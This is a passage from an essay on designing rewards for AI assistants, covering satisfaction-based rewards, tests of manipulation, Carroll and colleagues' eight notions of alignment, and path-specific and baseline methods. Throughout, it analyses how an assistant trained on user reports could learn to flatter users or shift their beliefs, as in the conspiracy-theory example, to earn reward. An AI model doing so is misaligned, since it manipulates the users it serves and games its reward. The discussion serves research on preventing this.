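An auditor who can run a randomised trial could catch some of these errors. The faulty graph predicts that flattery raises the report by only 0.8, all of it through mood, whereas the trial would show 1.7. But if the developer draws every arrow correctly and then approves the path through mood by counting mood as part of the user's experience, the model predicts 1.7, the trial confirms it, and flattery still earns more reward than help. No trial can reveal that the path was wrongly approved, so the developer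 should publish the list of approved paths separately from the graph, allowing outsiders to dispute each one separately.

### When a better mood counts as a benefit

On one view, wellbeing is how a person feels, so an assistant that cheers a user up has done them some good, and the cheering path deserves some credit. But a reward based on the Sunday report gives it the wrong amount. Suppose the jokes lift the user's mood by two points for half an hour and raise the Sunday answer by 0.3. Averaged over the week's 112 or so waking hours, the jokes raised the user's mood by roughly 0.01 points, so the report overstates their effect by a factor of more than thirty. A developer who holds this view should ask about mood at random moments during the week and reward the average.

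On another view, wellbeing is how well a person's life is going, and their mood when asked is noise. The afterglow is then noise too, even though real help caused it. Crediting it would reward the assistant more for helping people whose mood lifts easily than for helping others in equal need.

Both views hold that a joke told just before the question shouldn't earn 0.3, but they disagree about an assistant that makes a user laugh at breakfast every day for a year. If wellbeing is how one feels, that could be among the best things the assistant does. If wellbeing is how one's life goes, the laughter counts only so far as it improves the user's life, for instance because they value starting the day that way. Approving the afterglow also makes the reward easier to estimate, but that is no reason to think the afterglow is good for anyone.

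### Good advice also changes beliefs

Blocking every influence on beliefs would also block the tip about the choir, so the developer needs a test that separates advice from manipulation. Klenk reviews several proposed tests and asks whether each one picks out all manipulation and nothing else.

One popular test defines manipulation as hidden influence, which the target doesn't notice or couldn't easily notice. Klenk argues that this covers too much, because people make many ordinary decisions through mental processes they never notice. It also misses manipulation that is done openly. An estate agent may bake cookies before a viewing, and the buyers may know exactly why the house smells good and want it anyway. An assistant could pass the test by announcing, "I'm going to cheer you up before your question." Another objection is moral, since the test encourages everyone to expect victims to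 spot the trick.

Under another test, influence is manipulative if it *bypasses reason*. Klenk finds this too narrow, because peer pressure and charm can be manipulative without seeming to bypass anyone's reason, and too broad, because people accept most of what trustworthy sources tell them without deliberating, and nobody calls that manipulation. The second problem is serious for an assistant. A user who is told "the insurer has paid" may believe it without reasoning about it, so the test would block telling users facts, one of the most ordinary things an assistant does.

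A defender could reply that trusting a reliable source is reasonable even without deliberation. Klenk takes "reason" to mean conscious deliberation and says more elaborate readings have similar problems. Even if the reply works, the developer would need to model whether each user's trust in the assistant is justified, which is harder than modelling whether the user believes the assistant.

Kenton and colleagues combine several tests, counting an influence as manipulation if it bypasses reason, tricks the person or puts pressure on them. Klenk objects that the combined test wrongly flags any influence that one of its parts wrongly flags. Defining manipulation by the intention to trick someone works for fraudsters, but an AI system may have no intentions.

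Klenk prefers an *indifference* test, under which influence is manipulative if it aims at an effect and the choice of means isn't explained by an aim to show the person reasons. The test can apply to software if we ask what function a message serves. Suppose an assistant reminds the user that they finished their tax return. The reminder is manipulative if training selected it because it raises Sunday's satisfaction score, but not if the assistant gives it because the user is about to look for the form again. The words and their effect on the user are the same in both cases, so a developer can't apply the test by labelling arrows in the user model and has to apply it to the training objective instead. A path-specific reward might pass if the only approved influence on beliefs ran through reasons the user could assess.

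Someone who tells jokes to a grieving friend is aiming at an effect without offering reasons, so the indifference test would count this as manipulation, though few people would call it that.

### Eight answers to whose judgement counts

Most of these tests examine the influence itself. Another approach is to choose which version of the user should judge the result. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model a person whose *cognitive state*, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, can change. It therefore covers both beliefs and mood in the Sunday graph. Each state has its own way of scoring what the system does.

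In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this and scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who scores each further exposure at +100. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. They point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. For instance, someone might dread singing in public but, after three weeks in a choir, refuse to give it up. The mathematics is the same in both stories, so a correct user model doesn't determine which influence to approve.

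They compare eight notions of alignment, which differ in whose judgement counts.

| Notion | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at each moment, about that moment | Rewards making the user easier to please later |
| Final reward | The user at the end, about everything | Ignores objections the user had along the way |
| Initial reward | The user as they were at the start | Can lock people into old views |
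| Natural shifts | The user as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | May allow little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The user now, about the present step only | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One standard that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
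| Unambiguous desirability | Every state the user could reach, all of which must rate the system at least as highly as its absence | May allow only inaction |

The Sunday question comes closest to the final-reward notion, because the user judges the whole week at its end. Carroll and colleagues consider this notion even more open to manipulation than real-time reward. They place Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objective near the natural-shifts notion, which is safer but can still go wrong. To show how, they adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he will hate it if he becomes one. Without the system he never tries, so his natural self keeps the ambition. A system that serves this natural self will encourage him to write, and will continue even after he has become miserable.

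Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions either risk undesirable influence or are impractically cautious. Their examples are very small, and each proves only that a notion can fail in some case. A developer might reasonably accept a notion that fails for Derek if few users resemble him. However, the examples already assume full knowledge of how each person changes, so a better user model wouldn't remove the difficulty. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose judgement counts.

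### Letting users approve paths

One reply is to let each user decide. A user could tell the assistant that jokes count as help, but that it shouldn't comment on how the week went. The path-specific calculation would then credit only the paths that user approved. This works well for the disagreement about mood, since people who care most about how they feel could approve the cheering path for themselves.

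Users change their minds, and the assistant may be the cause. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that and order fast food. A developer has to decide which request to honour. Asking users every few months which paths they approve may not help, because a user whom the assistant has already changed may approve the change, as Bob the believer would approve more conspiracy theories. It seems sensible to collect the list of approved paths before the user starts using the assistant, and to have somebody other than the assistant ask for any revisions.

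Carroll and colleagues' mathematics can represent a preference about being influenced only indirectly, and they suggest adding a way for people to score the change itself. None of the experiments covered here trained an assistant on user-approved lists of paths.

Klenk recommends consulting the people a design affects, as well as analysing what the word "manipulation" means. A public consultation could set a minimum standard, for instance that no user's list of approved paths can include lies about their own week. It would also take some of the decision away from developers, whose commercial incentives will often conflict with users' wellbeing, as Carroll and colleagues note.

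### Credit that every candidate graph supports

A developer who isn't sure which graph is right can calculate each action's reward under several graphs and use the lowest. In the invented example, the correct graph gives 0.6 for help and 0 for flattery. The graph with the missing arrow gives 0.6 and 0.9, and the one that counts mood as experience gives 0.6 and 0.8. The lowest rewards are 0.6 for help and 0 for flattery, so the assistant helps.

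The method protects against flattery only if, for each path the assistant might exploit, at least one candidate graph blocks it. If the candidates don't include the correct graph, the lowest figure for flattery is 0.8, and the assistant flatters. But a single graph that assigns no credit to advice removes all credit for it, so the developer has to decide which graphs are too strict to include. That is partly a moral choice.

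Unambiguous desirability similarly gives every version of the user a veto, but Carroll and colleagues applied it only to small constructed examples. Farquhar and colleagues tried three baselines on their simulated news site, one at a time and with the same graph. Training on the lowest credit across several graphs of a person's reporting process appears untested.

### Comparing users with people who never met the assistant

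Developers could also estimate the baseline from people who don't use the assistant. If a lottery decides who gets access first, those still waiting show what the users' moods and beliefs would have been, on average, without it. The assistant can't alter this baseline by flattering its users, unless they pass on its influence to people on the waiting list.

Researchers have tried parts of this reply more than they have tried the others. The Facebook deactivation experiments compared users with people who had left the platform. Carroll and colleagues count their own recommender simulation and a 2021 study by Huszár and colleagues among the attempts to approximate a world without the system. These studies measured or simulated a system's influence, but none used real unexposed people to set the reward of an assistant in training.

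The waiting list gives only averages, so researchers can't use it to learn what a particular user's mood would have been without the assistant, which matters whenever belief and mood interact. The waiting group also receives no help, which is harder to justify the better the assistant is. If nearly everyone eventually has an assistant, the few people without one will be unusual, and their friends and colleagues will all be talking to one.
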